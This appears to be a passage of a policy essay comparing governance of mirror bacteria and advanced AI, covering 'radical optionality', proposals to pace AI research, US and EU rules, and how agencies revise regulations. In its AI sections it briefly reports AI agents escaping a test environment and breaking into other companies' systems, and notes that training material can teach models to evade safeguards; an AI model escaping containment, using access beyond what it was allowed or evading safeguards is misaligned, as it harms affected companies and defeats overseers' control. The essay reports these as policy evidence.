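Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life mostly uses one form of each. Its proteins are built from left-handed amino acids, for example, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed.

Such a bacterium could be dangerous because living things recognise one another largely by molecular shape. Immune systems might not detect it properly, many antibiotics might not work on it, and the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not attack it. It could then spread through people, animals, crops and the wild. It would struggle to digest much of the food that ordinary life produces, but some nutrients have no mirror form, and it might find enough of these to survive.

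Scientists used to see the same property as a safety feature. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* (2026), George Church and Ed Regis's book *Regenesis* proposed mirror life as a self-contained system that would not affect other organisms. In December 2024 a group of scientists, 38 according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, warned in *Science* that this isolation made mirror life dangerous. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a summary published with the warning, says that many researchers who had been working towards mirror life signed it after a more thorough discussion. They changed their minds by thinking through the mechanism, much as the experts on recombinant DNA did at Falmouth, though the Falmouth experts became less worried. There had been no accident or decisive experiment with mirror life.

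The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, however tight the containment, or fund attempts to do so. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, RAND, November 2026) says that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in the next 10 to 30 years. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that AI may speed up the work, although current models predict mirror components poorly because they have little training data.

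### How scientists, funders and governments have responded

The response so far has mostly been statements and advice. A declaration from a 2025 conference commemorating Asilomar said that nobody should create mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee went further, recommending a precautionary global moratorium. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, as a possible step toward government regulation of the key technologies.

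*Reflecting on chiral chimeric cancer and microbes* lists 2025 publications on the subject from the British and US governments, and a RAND paper that called for a moratorium until researchers had determined the size of the threat. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In February 2026 the World Health Organization published *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life*, which says that scientists have begun early work towards mirror bacteria. In March the UN's scientific advisers concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing. In their brief, which the United Nations University quotes, they rate the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high".

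Private funders have done less. No large non-governmental funder had adopted a specific policy on mirror biology when the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters whether any would restrict it by the end of 2030. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, told The Biologist that the lack of an immediate moratorium was disappointing.

The main difficulty is deciding where research should stop. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) found no known groups trying to make mirror organisms. But many biologists make mirror molecules, which could become drugs that last longer in the body, and others are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch. Progress in both fields could make mirror bacteria feasible without anyone intending it. Scientists disagree about the mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the structure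 that assembles proteins in cells. Some say making one would bring mirror life closer for little benefit, and others consider it a useful tool that is still far from a living cell.

Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that explores mirror proteins, told the magazine that mirror molecules are "very useful and not very dangerous", while mirror bacteria are the reverse. Oehm wants the line drawn well before the creation of a mirror bacterium, because if it is drawn at the last step, even a small violation puts the world at risk. The same reasoning supports setting a trigger well below the level at which harm begins.

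### The critics

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the warning exaggerates the danger. In some animal studies, short chains of mirror amino acids provoked strong immune responses. He adds that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells and that chemists could fairly easily make mirror versions of others. He expects mirror organisms to be less of a threat than drug-resistant germs. The American Association of Immunologists reported similar criticism in AAI (2025), including that the warning said too little about how the immune system could respond. Ruslan Medzhitov, an immunologist who co-wrote the technical report behind the warning, replied that everyone needed to agree on how to proceed because an escape could devastate the world.

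Later research partly supports Perrin. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (2026) cites a vaccine that produced antibodies against a natural bacterial coating made of mirror amino acids, so the body would not be completely defenceless. But the paper also predicts that an important part of the immune response would fail, and *Microbial Primer* (2026) predicts that the body's early defences would be heavily impaired. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* (2026) found in simulations that antibiotics bind less well to mirror targets.

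Perrin's argument is also mainly about patients, whom doctors can treat with antibiotics. Nobody can treat a forest or an ocean that way. To show that mirror bacteria are safe, scientists would need good evidence about crops and wild species as well as people. The critics have given good reasons to doubt the worst predictions, but not good reasons to go ahead.

### Whether a stop before creation is adaptive

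A ban on something that doesn't exist looks like strong precaution, the opposite of adaptive governance. The usual weakness of such a ban is that it also prevents people from gathering the evidence that could justify lifting it.

This weakness largely doesn't apply to mirror bacteria, because scientists can study the danger without making the organism. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience offers grants for research on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would still work. Researchers can simulate drugs on a computer and could test containment methods on ordinary bacteria. A ban is adaptive governance that starts strict, rather than just a prohibition, if it comes with this research, a review date and a statement of what would change it. The conference declaration partly meets these conditions, since it names the evidence that would matter but leaves open who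 should judge it and when.

Lifting the ban would require very strong evidence. Suppose a scientist thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that mirror bacteria would spread and do severe harm. A finding that is ten times as likely if they are harmless would bring this down to 9 per cent, and a second, independent finding of the same strength would bring it down to 1 per cent. Even 1 per cent is far too high for an organism that offers little beyond what mirror molecules already provide. *Reflecting on chiral chimeric cancer and microbes* suggests that such organisms might carry drugs or vaccines, but scientists have other ways to do that. Several independent lines of evidence could in principle justify lifting the ban, but the decision might also depend on finding a much better reason to make the organism.

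Research is more likely to change the rules for the steps leading up to mirror bacteria. Regulators could allow more complex mirror components if immune systems turned out to cope well, or stop the work earlier if they coped badly. One proposal would let companies sell mirror DNA containing a few genes but not a large part of a genome, and regulators could move that limit as they learned more. It therefore makes sense to have a fixed limit on the organism itself and adaptive rules for the steps leading up to it.

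### The two cases compared

| | Asteroid mining | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | People may be able to push a shifted asteroid away again | Probably nobody could recall an organism that had spread |
| Warning time | Usually years or decades, but less if the asteroid is out of view | Possibly none before it had spread |
| Containment | Each mission affects one asteroid or a few near it | A single escape could be enough |
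| Cost of early rules | Paperwork, some loss of secrecy, perhaps higher insurance | Low for a ban on the organism, higher for limits on useful components |
| Who can act | The few governments that license missions, and the UN | Funders, laboratories, DNA suppliers and governments in many countries |

Reversibility and warning time matter most. An asteroid on a dangerous path usually gives people time to act, so mining companies and regulators can make small mistakes and learn from them. However, nobody has yet shown how to deflect an asteroid wider than a kilometre, and no mission is ready for one that appears at short notice. With mirror bacteria, the first clear sign of danger might be an outbreak. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* (2026) proposes a way to detect mirror life by the light it gives off, which could provide some warning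 but wouldn't remove the organism. A small trial would not help either, because the bacteria might escape and spread.

Regulating early would sacrifice little in either case. Asteroid miners would keep nearly all the benefits of mining under a duty to report, and a binding cap on how far they may shift an orbit can wait until somebody has measured the effects. A ban on mirror bacteria would sacrifice little because few people want them. More would be lost as regulators extended the ban towards mirror ribosomes and other components, so they would most need evidence and a way to correct mistakes there.

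It is much clearer who should act on asteroids than on mirror bacteria. An asteroid mission needs a rocket and usually a licence, so a handful of governments could regulate most of the industry even if the UN talks fail. Mirror biology has no similar bottleneck. Few groups have the skills today, but the UN's scientific advisers warn that further progress could make the work cheaper and open it to more people. A ban would therefore reach a larger share of those able to do the work if it came early.

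This is also why a government with time for only one of these cases should start with mirror bacteria. If asteroid orbits are missing from the principles in 2027, adding them later will be harder, but governments will probably still have many years before mining becomes common. Mirror bacteria are probably at least ten years away too, but nobody could undo an escape, and Oehm says that some of the lines scientists might want to draw "are being eroded right now".

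## Building regulatory capacity before writing restrictive rules

Scientists can name mirror bacteria as something nobody should make, but AI researchers disagree about which systems would be dangerous and how soon anyone will build them. In April 2026, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, proposed a strategy for this situation called "radical optionality". They argue that a government should write few restrictive rules for AI now, but invest heavily in the staff, information and legal powers it would need to write good ones later.

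Winter and Bullock think some policies make the public safer while barely slowing AI companies, so taxpayers bear most of the cost. The government would be paying to keep its future options open without a pause, and people could keep using the technology in the meantime.

### The four assumptions

Winter and Bullock base their case on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that somebody will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
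2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the systems exist.

They don't defend the first assumption, but it requires only that transformative AI be a real possibility. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, gathered recent evidence in a report on automating AI research. The length of the software tasks that AI models can complete, measured by the time people need to do them, has been doubling about every seven months. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028. However, the research group Epoch AI had found no recent speed-up in AI progress as of August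 2026, and company leaders have commercial reasons to predict fast progress. Neither of these points comes close to ruling out transformative AI.

*A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, by Caleb Watney, head of public policy at the funder Coefficient Giving, contains a good example of the second assumption. Watney recalls that two or three years ago AI safety researchers wanted developers to train models on alignment research, so that the models would understand what people wanted from them. The emerging view is that developers should avoid this, because the same material can teach a model to evade safeguards. A law that had required such training might now be doing harm.

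But some risks are less uncertain than others. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). AI's ability to help hackers is no longer speculative, so the second assumption is a reason to postpone some rules, but not all of them.

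Events have supported the third assumption. The Trump administration prefers cooperating with AI companies to regulating them, yet it intervened. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's models. "Inevitably" is still a strong word, but intervention by a government that dislikes regulation is very good evidence for the assumption.

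The fourth assumption is harder to judge. Watney notes that the United States created NASA within a year of the Soviet launch of Sputnik, which suggests that governments can build institutions quickly in a crisis. But NASA took over an aeronautics agency with about 8,000 employees, so the speed depended on existing capacity. The fourth assumption is also hard to reconcile with the first. If building capacity takes three years and the forecasts of 2028 are right, a government that began in 2026 would finish too late.

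### The measures and what they would make possible

Several of the measures would give governments information. Transparency duties require companies to publish facts about their models so that outside researchers can check them, while reporting duties require companies to send more sensitive details to a government office. If a model later turned out to be dangerous, an agency with several years of reports could tell whether that model was an exception and aim a rule at the practice that caused the problem.

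Winter and Bullock consider the reporting burden tiny. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required about five companies to each email the government every few months. This description leaves out the work needed to prepare the emails, although the largest developers already do much of the testing. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to the proposal but did not object to its basic idea. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on.

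Audits would show whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. A government could then decide which voluntary promises it needs to turn into law.

**Whistleblower protection** shields employees who disclose dangers that their company leaves out of its reports. California's AI transparency law, SB 53, protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage such risks. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger even when nobody has broken a law. Winter and Bullock think protecting such reports matters because a company could probably have legally released a model like Mythos without warning.

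In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into other companies' systems. OpenAI disclosed the incident, but IFP points out that neither SB 53 nor New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, would have required it to.

**Information sharing** means setting up secure channels between agencies, and between allied governments, before an emergency. Winter and Bullock also want guidance stating that companies can exchange safety information without breaking competition law. **Flexible definitions** let an agency decide which models a rule covers, since an agency can update a definition faster than a legislature can.

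Officials would learn from evaluations what the tests can measure, which they need to know before they can set a sensible trigger. In the United States, Winter and Bullock would start by establishing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, in law and giving it more money and a wider mandate.

**Security** matters because withholding a dangerous model is useless once a foreign government has stolen its weights (the numbers produced by training). The federal government could write voluntary security standards and make them a condition of its contracts.

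Hiring matters most, because every other measure depends on people who understand the technology. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding that CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, receives. Governments can't match the salaries at AI companies, so Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve of private experts whom officials could call on in an emergency. They also suggest that governments deliberately employ more experts than current rules require.

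They also advise Congress not to override state AI laws before it has federal rules to replace them. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. Congress enacted only 27 bills in 2023, so the ban might have stayed in force for years without any federal rules to replace the state laws.

A reader of AI Frontiers, which published a shorter version of the argument, commented that the list omits regulators' need to reconstruct what an AI system did, including which sources it used and where a human had authority. Without those records, authority to intervene is of limited use.

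### Spending almost without limit

The word "radical" refers to the money. In the April essay, Winter and Bullock want governments to put "an almost unlimited amount" of money, effort and political capital into keeping their options open. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes a version with the milder wording "an extraordinary amount" in *Import AI 456*. He agrees with all the recommendations.

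Winter and Bullock argue that even if a measure has a 95 per cent chance of being a waste of money, a 5 per cent chance of "some positive impact" on such an important invention would justify the cost a thousand times over. That depends on the size of the impact, because a measure with a 5 per cent chance of working is worth its cost only if success would bring benefits more than 20 times that cost.

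IFP recommends spending $84 million a year on CAISI. If that spending has a 5 per cent chance of working, it would have to bring benefits of $1.68 billion in the case where it works to break even. If a good transition to transformative AI is worth $100 trillion more than a bad one, a little less than the world's yearly output, CAISI would then need to raise the chance of a good transition by only about 0.0017 percentage points. For the expected benefits to be a thousand times the cost, it would need to raise that chance by 1.7 points, which is possible but far from obvious. A $100 billion programme with the same 5 per cent chance of working would have to raise it by 2 points to break even.

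So the argument easily justifies a larger CAISI, but it doesn't justify unlimited spending. It also compares each measure with doing nothing, when the real alternative may be another measure with a 10 per cent chance of working. If the first measure also had a 5 per cent chance of doing equally large harm, its expected benefit would be zero. Winter and Bullock exclude counterproductive measures, but their second assumption implies that a government will sometimes fail to recognise them.

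Money is also the easiest of the three resources to find. Congress passes so few laws that political capital for AI bills is scarce, and Watney expects people to be scarcer than funding. The disagreement over "almost unlimited" matters little in practice for now, because the United States has not yet settled on spending even $84 million.

### The objections

If AI progress stalls, governments may never use the capacity they have built. Winter and Bullock accept that most of their measures would then be redundant. The loss would be modest. Ten years of CAISI at $84 million a year would cost $840 million, and its tests would still help with ordinary problems such as software security.

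It would be worse if a government had the capacity and failed to use it when it should. A reader of Bullock (2026), a July restatement of the case, observed that deciding when to exercise the option is the harder problem. As a form of adaptive governance, radical optionality is strong on monitoring but weak on specifying when to act. Winter and Bullock say that substantive regulation could become necessary once transformative AI is imminent and "dire risks to public safety are manifesting", but they name no indicator or threshold that would require anyone to act. They call if-then rules useful but don't propose one.

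Bullock describes a different worry among libertarians, that a government given new powers will invent reasons to use them. He concedes that he can't promise nobody will abuse them. The April essay relies on oversight by elected politicians and leaves out wider emergency powers because a government could use them against its opponents. As an example of misuse, Winter and Bullock say the Department of War appeared to be using powers meant for use against foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute. They also suggest that governments should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

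Reporting duties and evaluations are much harder to abuse than emergency powers, but Clark doubts they are as harmless as Winter and Bullock claim, because a motivated government can stretch an authority well beyond what its drafters intended. White House oversight is also a poor safeguard against abuse that comes from the White House. Another reader of Bullock's article pointed to a Supreme Court ruling of June 2026 that ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which has often acted as America's technology regulator. If a president can dismiss its leaders at will, the agency will find it harder to build an expert staff that both parties trust.

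Burdens that start out "negligible" can grow. An executive order in June asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess advanced models before release, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. By December the administration was in effect requiring approval before release, in the judgement of Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. This change happened within six months and without a new statute. Winter and Bullock could reply that a better-informed government would have intervened less heavily, which is plausible but untested.

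Some people would rather leave standards for AI companies to private bodies. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has proposed that competing private organisations set and check them. Winter and Bullock like much of this proposal, but point out that such schemes still need a competent government office to license the private regulators and remove bad ones. An industry group also cannot force a company to follow its standards.

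People who want immediate binding limits object that waiting may forfeit options. If the length of tasks AI models can complete keeps doubling at the rate IFP gives, it would grow about 35-fold during a three-year programme of capacity building. Nobody can recall a model if a company publishes its weights in the meantime, and the industry keeps getting harder to restrain. Axios reports that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market is now tied to AI, so a limit that slowed the industry could hurt millions of savers.

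Winter and Bullock have two good replies. The first is that limits need people who can enforce them. In an interview with the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, they warned that Europe risks regulating without that expertise (summarised in Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026), *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*). The second is that supporters of strict limits should back capacity-building measures anyway while campaigning for more. The second reply is right unless legislators conclude that a measure such as a bigger testing institute makes limits unnecessary.

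Their third reply has held up less well. In April they argued that their measures were more politically realistic than sweeping limits, and that a treaty against advanced AI development had no real chance in the near future. There is still no treaty, but by December members of Congress had drafted a bill that would let officials cap the speed of AI progress.

### Proposals to pace AI research

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,300 people have signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories think that their companies may be close to automating AI research and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately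 pace the frontier of automated AI development".

Like Winter and Bullock, the signatories are asking for an option rather than immediate limits, but they want a more specific one, the ability to slow every leading developer at once. They say that no company or country will slow down alone while its rivals continue. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive.

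The letter is unusual evidence because its signatories see unreleased systems and many would lose money if progress slowed, but it contains no data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped with the wording, which raises the usual worry about firms shaping their own rules. Fortune called the language "slightly vague", and a government could satisfy the request with anything from a research grant to a treaty.

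IFP found empirical support for the letter's claim that AI companies are automating their research, but thought the claims that this is dangerous and that pacing is the answer rested more on qualitative arguments. Under IFP's definition of "pacing", experts would specify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety research, protection against misuse, or wider use of existing AI. Pacing in this sense would still allow AI to improve faster than it does today.

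This comes closer to planned adaptation than radical optionality does, because it links a trigger to a prepared response. However, IFP leaves CAISI to work out the thresholds, and doesn't ask companies or the government to commit to the resulting guidelines. Its 23 recommendations otherwise resemble Winter and Bullock's, and also favor measures that have little downside if the danger never appears. IFP would also place CAISI staff inside AI companies and tighten export controls on chips, to give the United States more time.

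The largest addition is verification. Two rivals will agree to slow down only if each can check on the other, as the nuclear powers found. One method is to record how much power a data centre draws and infer what kind of work its computers are doing. Another is to rerun a small sample of the computations and see whether the results match. None of these technologies is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on them. IFP warns that without them, governments could police an agreement only by intrusive inspections or by shutting data centres down. Verification research is therefore a good example of an option that needs funding years before it is used.

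Watney also wants to build institutions that keep options open, and quotes Winter and Bullock with approval. His proposals include independent auditors and an agency that would investigate AI accidents as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. Big policy changes tend to come suddenly after a shock, so he wants experts to draft legislation beforehand. He acknowledges that gradual improvement may be too slow, and that institutions may have to fit a decade of trial and error into a few years.

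### What governments had adopted by December 2026

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Laws in California and New York and an EU code of practice, but no federal law |
| Reporting to the US government | Proposed in several bills |
| Audits | A voluntary promise by six companies |
| Whistleblower protection | Limited protection in California; a federal bill was still pending in the summer |
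| Evaluations | Government testing before release, under an executive order |
| Funding for CAISI | A House committee approved a bill in June |

The committee's bill would put CAISI into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

The promise on audits comes from a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that President Trump and six companies signed in September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president presented it as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have agreed to hire external safety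 auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Audits can produce the information that Winter and Bullock want, but a company that leaves the accord can stop supplying it.

Congress has moved towards their position on state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years and put existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). None of the three main bills before Congress in December would override stronger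 state laws.

Hashim and colleagues compare those three bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, so they go well beyond building capacity. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies. It would also let CAISI require limits on how fast a developer's AI improves, giving legal force to the pacing that the July signatories asked for.

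Under the SAFE AI Act the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If AI progress continues at the rate IFP reports, models would by then be completing tasks about six times as long as those they could complete when the bill passed.

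## What institutions need in order to revise rules

A regulator of the kind proposed in the AI bills before Congress would have to notice when its rules had stopped working and then change them. This takes access to information, expertise, legal authority, speed, money, independence and legitimacy, which together make up institutional capacity. An agency that lacks any one of these may fail to revise a rule.

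### The parts of institutional capacity

An agency needs access to information to tell when an indicator has passed its trigger. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the EU's AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

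Without expertise, officials may have data but focus on the wrong part of it. American air-quality regulators first measured the total quantity of particles in the air because they were worried about visible black smoke. Later studies linked illness most strongly to smaller particles. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then set limits for particles under 10 micrometres across, and later for those under 2.5. If nobody at the agency had been able to follow that research, it could have kept meeting its original target without monitoring the particles most strongly linked to illness.

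A body without legal authority depends on someone else to act. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, investigates plane crashes but cannot change aviation rules. Even so, McCray and colleagues reported in 2010 that the board had issued well over 10,000 recommendations on all forms of transport, and that the responsible authorities had carried out more than 80 per cent of them. This suggests that advice can work if the adviser is respected and a crash has drawn wide attention.

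The board's history also shows why independence matters. An agency that certified an aircraft has an obvious reason to avoid finding that the certification was a mistake. The board was part of the Department of Transportation when cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 aircraft in 1974. Critics accused the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House of resisting the board's recommendations on the problem, and Congress made the board independent the following year.

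Reviews can lapse for lack of money without anyone deciding to end them. An expert panel at the National Academies used to update America's recommended daily allowances of nutrients about every five years. The National Institutes of Health provided its core funding until 1995, and since then the panel has had to find sponsors for each review. The 2008 review of vitamin D and calcium needed nine government agencies as sponsors, two of them Canadian.

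Speed matters because a slow institution has to act on weaker evidence, as the lead-time calculation showed. The EPA has often missed the five-year deadline for reviewing its air-quality standards, and it began several reviews only after lawsuits. Such delays are a smaller problem for soot, which changes little from decade to decade, than for AI. At the rate IFP reports, the length of the tasks AI models can complete would grow about 380-fold in five years.

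Legitimacy is the least tangible thing institutions need. Officials fear that revising a rule will look like flip-flopping, and that firms will resent complying with a rule the agency may soon soften. If firms expect the next government to reverse every revision, many will wait rather than comply.

Weak capacity is so damaging because a failure in one part can stop the whole revision. Suppose a revision needs all seven parts to work, and each works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The revision then succeeds 48 per cent of the time. If six parts instead work 95 per cent of the time and one works only 30 per cent of the time, the revision succeeds 22 per cent of the time. Perfecting the six good parts would raise this to only 30 per cent, whereas doubling the reliability of the weak one would raise it to 44 per cent. In reality the parts affect one another, since money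 pays for expertise and expertise speeds up the work, but it still makes sense to find the weakest part before spending on the rest.

### How often planned revision happens

McCray and colleagues tried to find out how many American programmes actually revise their rules as knowledge improves. They collected 32 federal initiatives that were supposed to review existing rules. They found eleven in a summary of the reviews that President George H. W. Bush ordered in 1992, and twelve by asking lawyers, officials and others. The remaining nine were government-wide measures, such as presidential orders for every agency to review its old rules.

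McCray and colleagues then applied two tests. The first was whether the review had taken place and led to substantive changes. More than half of the initiatives failed it. Six of those were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and they could not confirm that any agency had done so.

The second test was whether the programme had committed in advance to reconsider the rule and had a way to gather new evidence. Some agencies had changed rules without gathering new evidence, while others had studied their rules but not changed them. The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies on the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used them to adjust a rule.

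Five of the 32 programmes (16 per cent) passed both tests. They cover air quality, aviation safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition. The share among all rules must be far lower, because the list contained only initiatives with some reputation for review. The search was informal, so it may also have missed some good programmes. The drug programme was a weak example, since it relied on busy doctors to suspect that a medicine they had prescribed was doing harm and to report it.

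All five separate the people who assess the evidence from the people who decide whether to change the rule. Where McCray and colleagues could trace an arrangement's origin, it came from outside the agency. Congress added the five-year air-quality reviews as a last-minute detail of a 1977 law, and later gave the EPA more money for research on particles than it had asked for. No agency, industry or campaign group had pushed for such a system. McCray and colleagues guess that firms prefer a bad rule to a changing one, and that campaigners fear having to fight richer opponents repeatedly.

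Review clauses have since become common practice in EU laws, following a 2016 agreement between the EU institutions, according to *Review clauses in EU legislation* (2024), from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS). The six unconfirmed American promises are a reason not to assume that the promised reviews take place. *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, a 2026 essay in The Regulatory Review by two scholars of technology governance, gives one reason why rules persist: nobody is keen to reopen an agreement that was hard to reach.

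### Interviews with policymakers

People who work on catastrophic risk are not optimistic about the institutions either. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on the governance of AI or biotechnology in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations, the European Commission, civil society or companies. The interviews took place between late 2019 and the end of 2020 and lasted 30 to 80 minutes each.

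The interviewees widely regarded existing policies as inadequate, whichever technology they worked on. Several thought governments would improve them only after a disaster. In late 2019, a senior government adviser predicted that the world would take pandemics seriously only after a disaster, and that by then it would be too late.

Interviewees mostly blamed incentives and lack of time. Public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because politicians treat each emergency as an unpredictable event. One interviewee compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who can't think beyond the next thing. Another said that when a health ministry asks the treasury for money for "preparedness", the treasury asks what that means and what the return is, and there is no standard answer. The other main obstacle was economic and strategic competition between countries, which was harder to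 address because nobody identified an opportunity to reduce it.

Some of these problems may take little effort to fix. One interviewee persuaded a congressional staff member to change a small piece of wording in a directive, which led to significant spending on ethics research relevant to catastrophic risk. The member of Congress neither cared about the issue nor understood it. Apparently the research hadn't happened earlier only because nobody had got round to it. Another interviewee warned that officials can rarely make a difference once political positions have hardened, which is a reason to settle the wording of a review duty early.

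Nathan and Hyams found their sixteen interviewees through trusted contacts and those contacts' acquaintances, so the sample can't represent policymakers in general, and they don't claim it does. People who agree to discuss catastrophic risk are probably more worried about it than their colleagues. Still, the interviews fit the American survey well. If officials are too busy to think about next year's risks, they will not reopen old rules on their own initiative, so someone has to set a date for the review and fund it.

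### Two ways to write a threshold

How easily a rule can be revised depends on who has the authority to change it. California's SB 1047, an AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the cost threshold, apart from an annual adjustment for inflation.

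Because a model had to meet both conditions, the fixed cost threshold would have limited what the agency could achieve by changing the computing threshold. Suppose a training run costs $150 million and the price of computing falls by 30 per cent a year. Two years later the same run costs $73.5 million, and an equally capable model is no longer covered by the law. The agency could not have brought that model back under the law by lowering the computing threshold, however far.

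The bill fixed the cost to assure start-ups and universities that no official could later extend the law to them. This is valuable because firms invest more readily when they know which rules will apply. An agency that could change both numbers could not have given that assurance. Newsom objected for a different reason, that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. His veto message added that "adaptability is critical".

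SB 53, which California passed a year later, is a compromise. It keeps the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and requires the state's technology department to recommend changes to these definitions every year from 2027. Like the five American programmes, it separates learning from changing the rules, but it leaves the changes to the legislature, the slowest body involved.

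The EU's AI Act gives far more power to the executive. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ operations to train it, and the developer must then assess and reduce the risks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change this number by a "delegated act". The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects within three months. Either can extend that period by three months or revoke the Commission's power to make such changes.

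The Commission can also change the list of "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), it can add a use only if the use falls within one of eight existing areas and is at least as risky as those already on the list. It can remove a use only if it shows that the risk is no longer high and that people would remain as well protected. Adding a ninth area, banning a new practice or redefining an AI system requires a new law.

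The Commission can update numbers and examples, while elected legislators keep control of what the Act covers. This division is sensible for legitimacy, but it will work badly if AI becomes dangerous in a way that fits none of the Act's categories.

### What the EU has revised and what it has delayed

The Act also has an unusually full set of review duties, which the European Commission's *Article 112* sets out.

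| When | What the Commission must review |
|---|---|
| Every year | The high-risk uses and the banned practices |
| By August 2028, then every four years | The high-risk areas, the transparency rules and the system of supervision |
| By August 2028 | Whether the AI Office, its enforcement body, has enough powers and resources |
| By August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act, including whether the EU needs a separate AI agency |
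| By August 2031 | Enforcement |

The Commission published its first annual review in May 2026. It had consulted the member states and the public, and examined 3,791 incidents from a database that mostly collects media reports. Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, and about 30 per cent deserved a closer look. Most member states saw no need to change anything, because the rules had barely begun to apply and the states had no experience with them. The incident data ended in May 2025, a year before the review was published.

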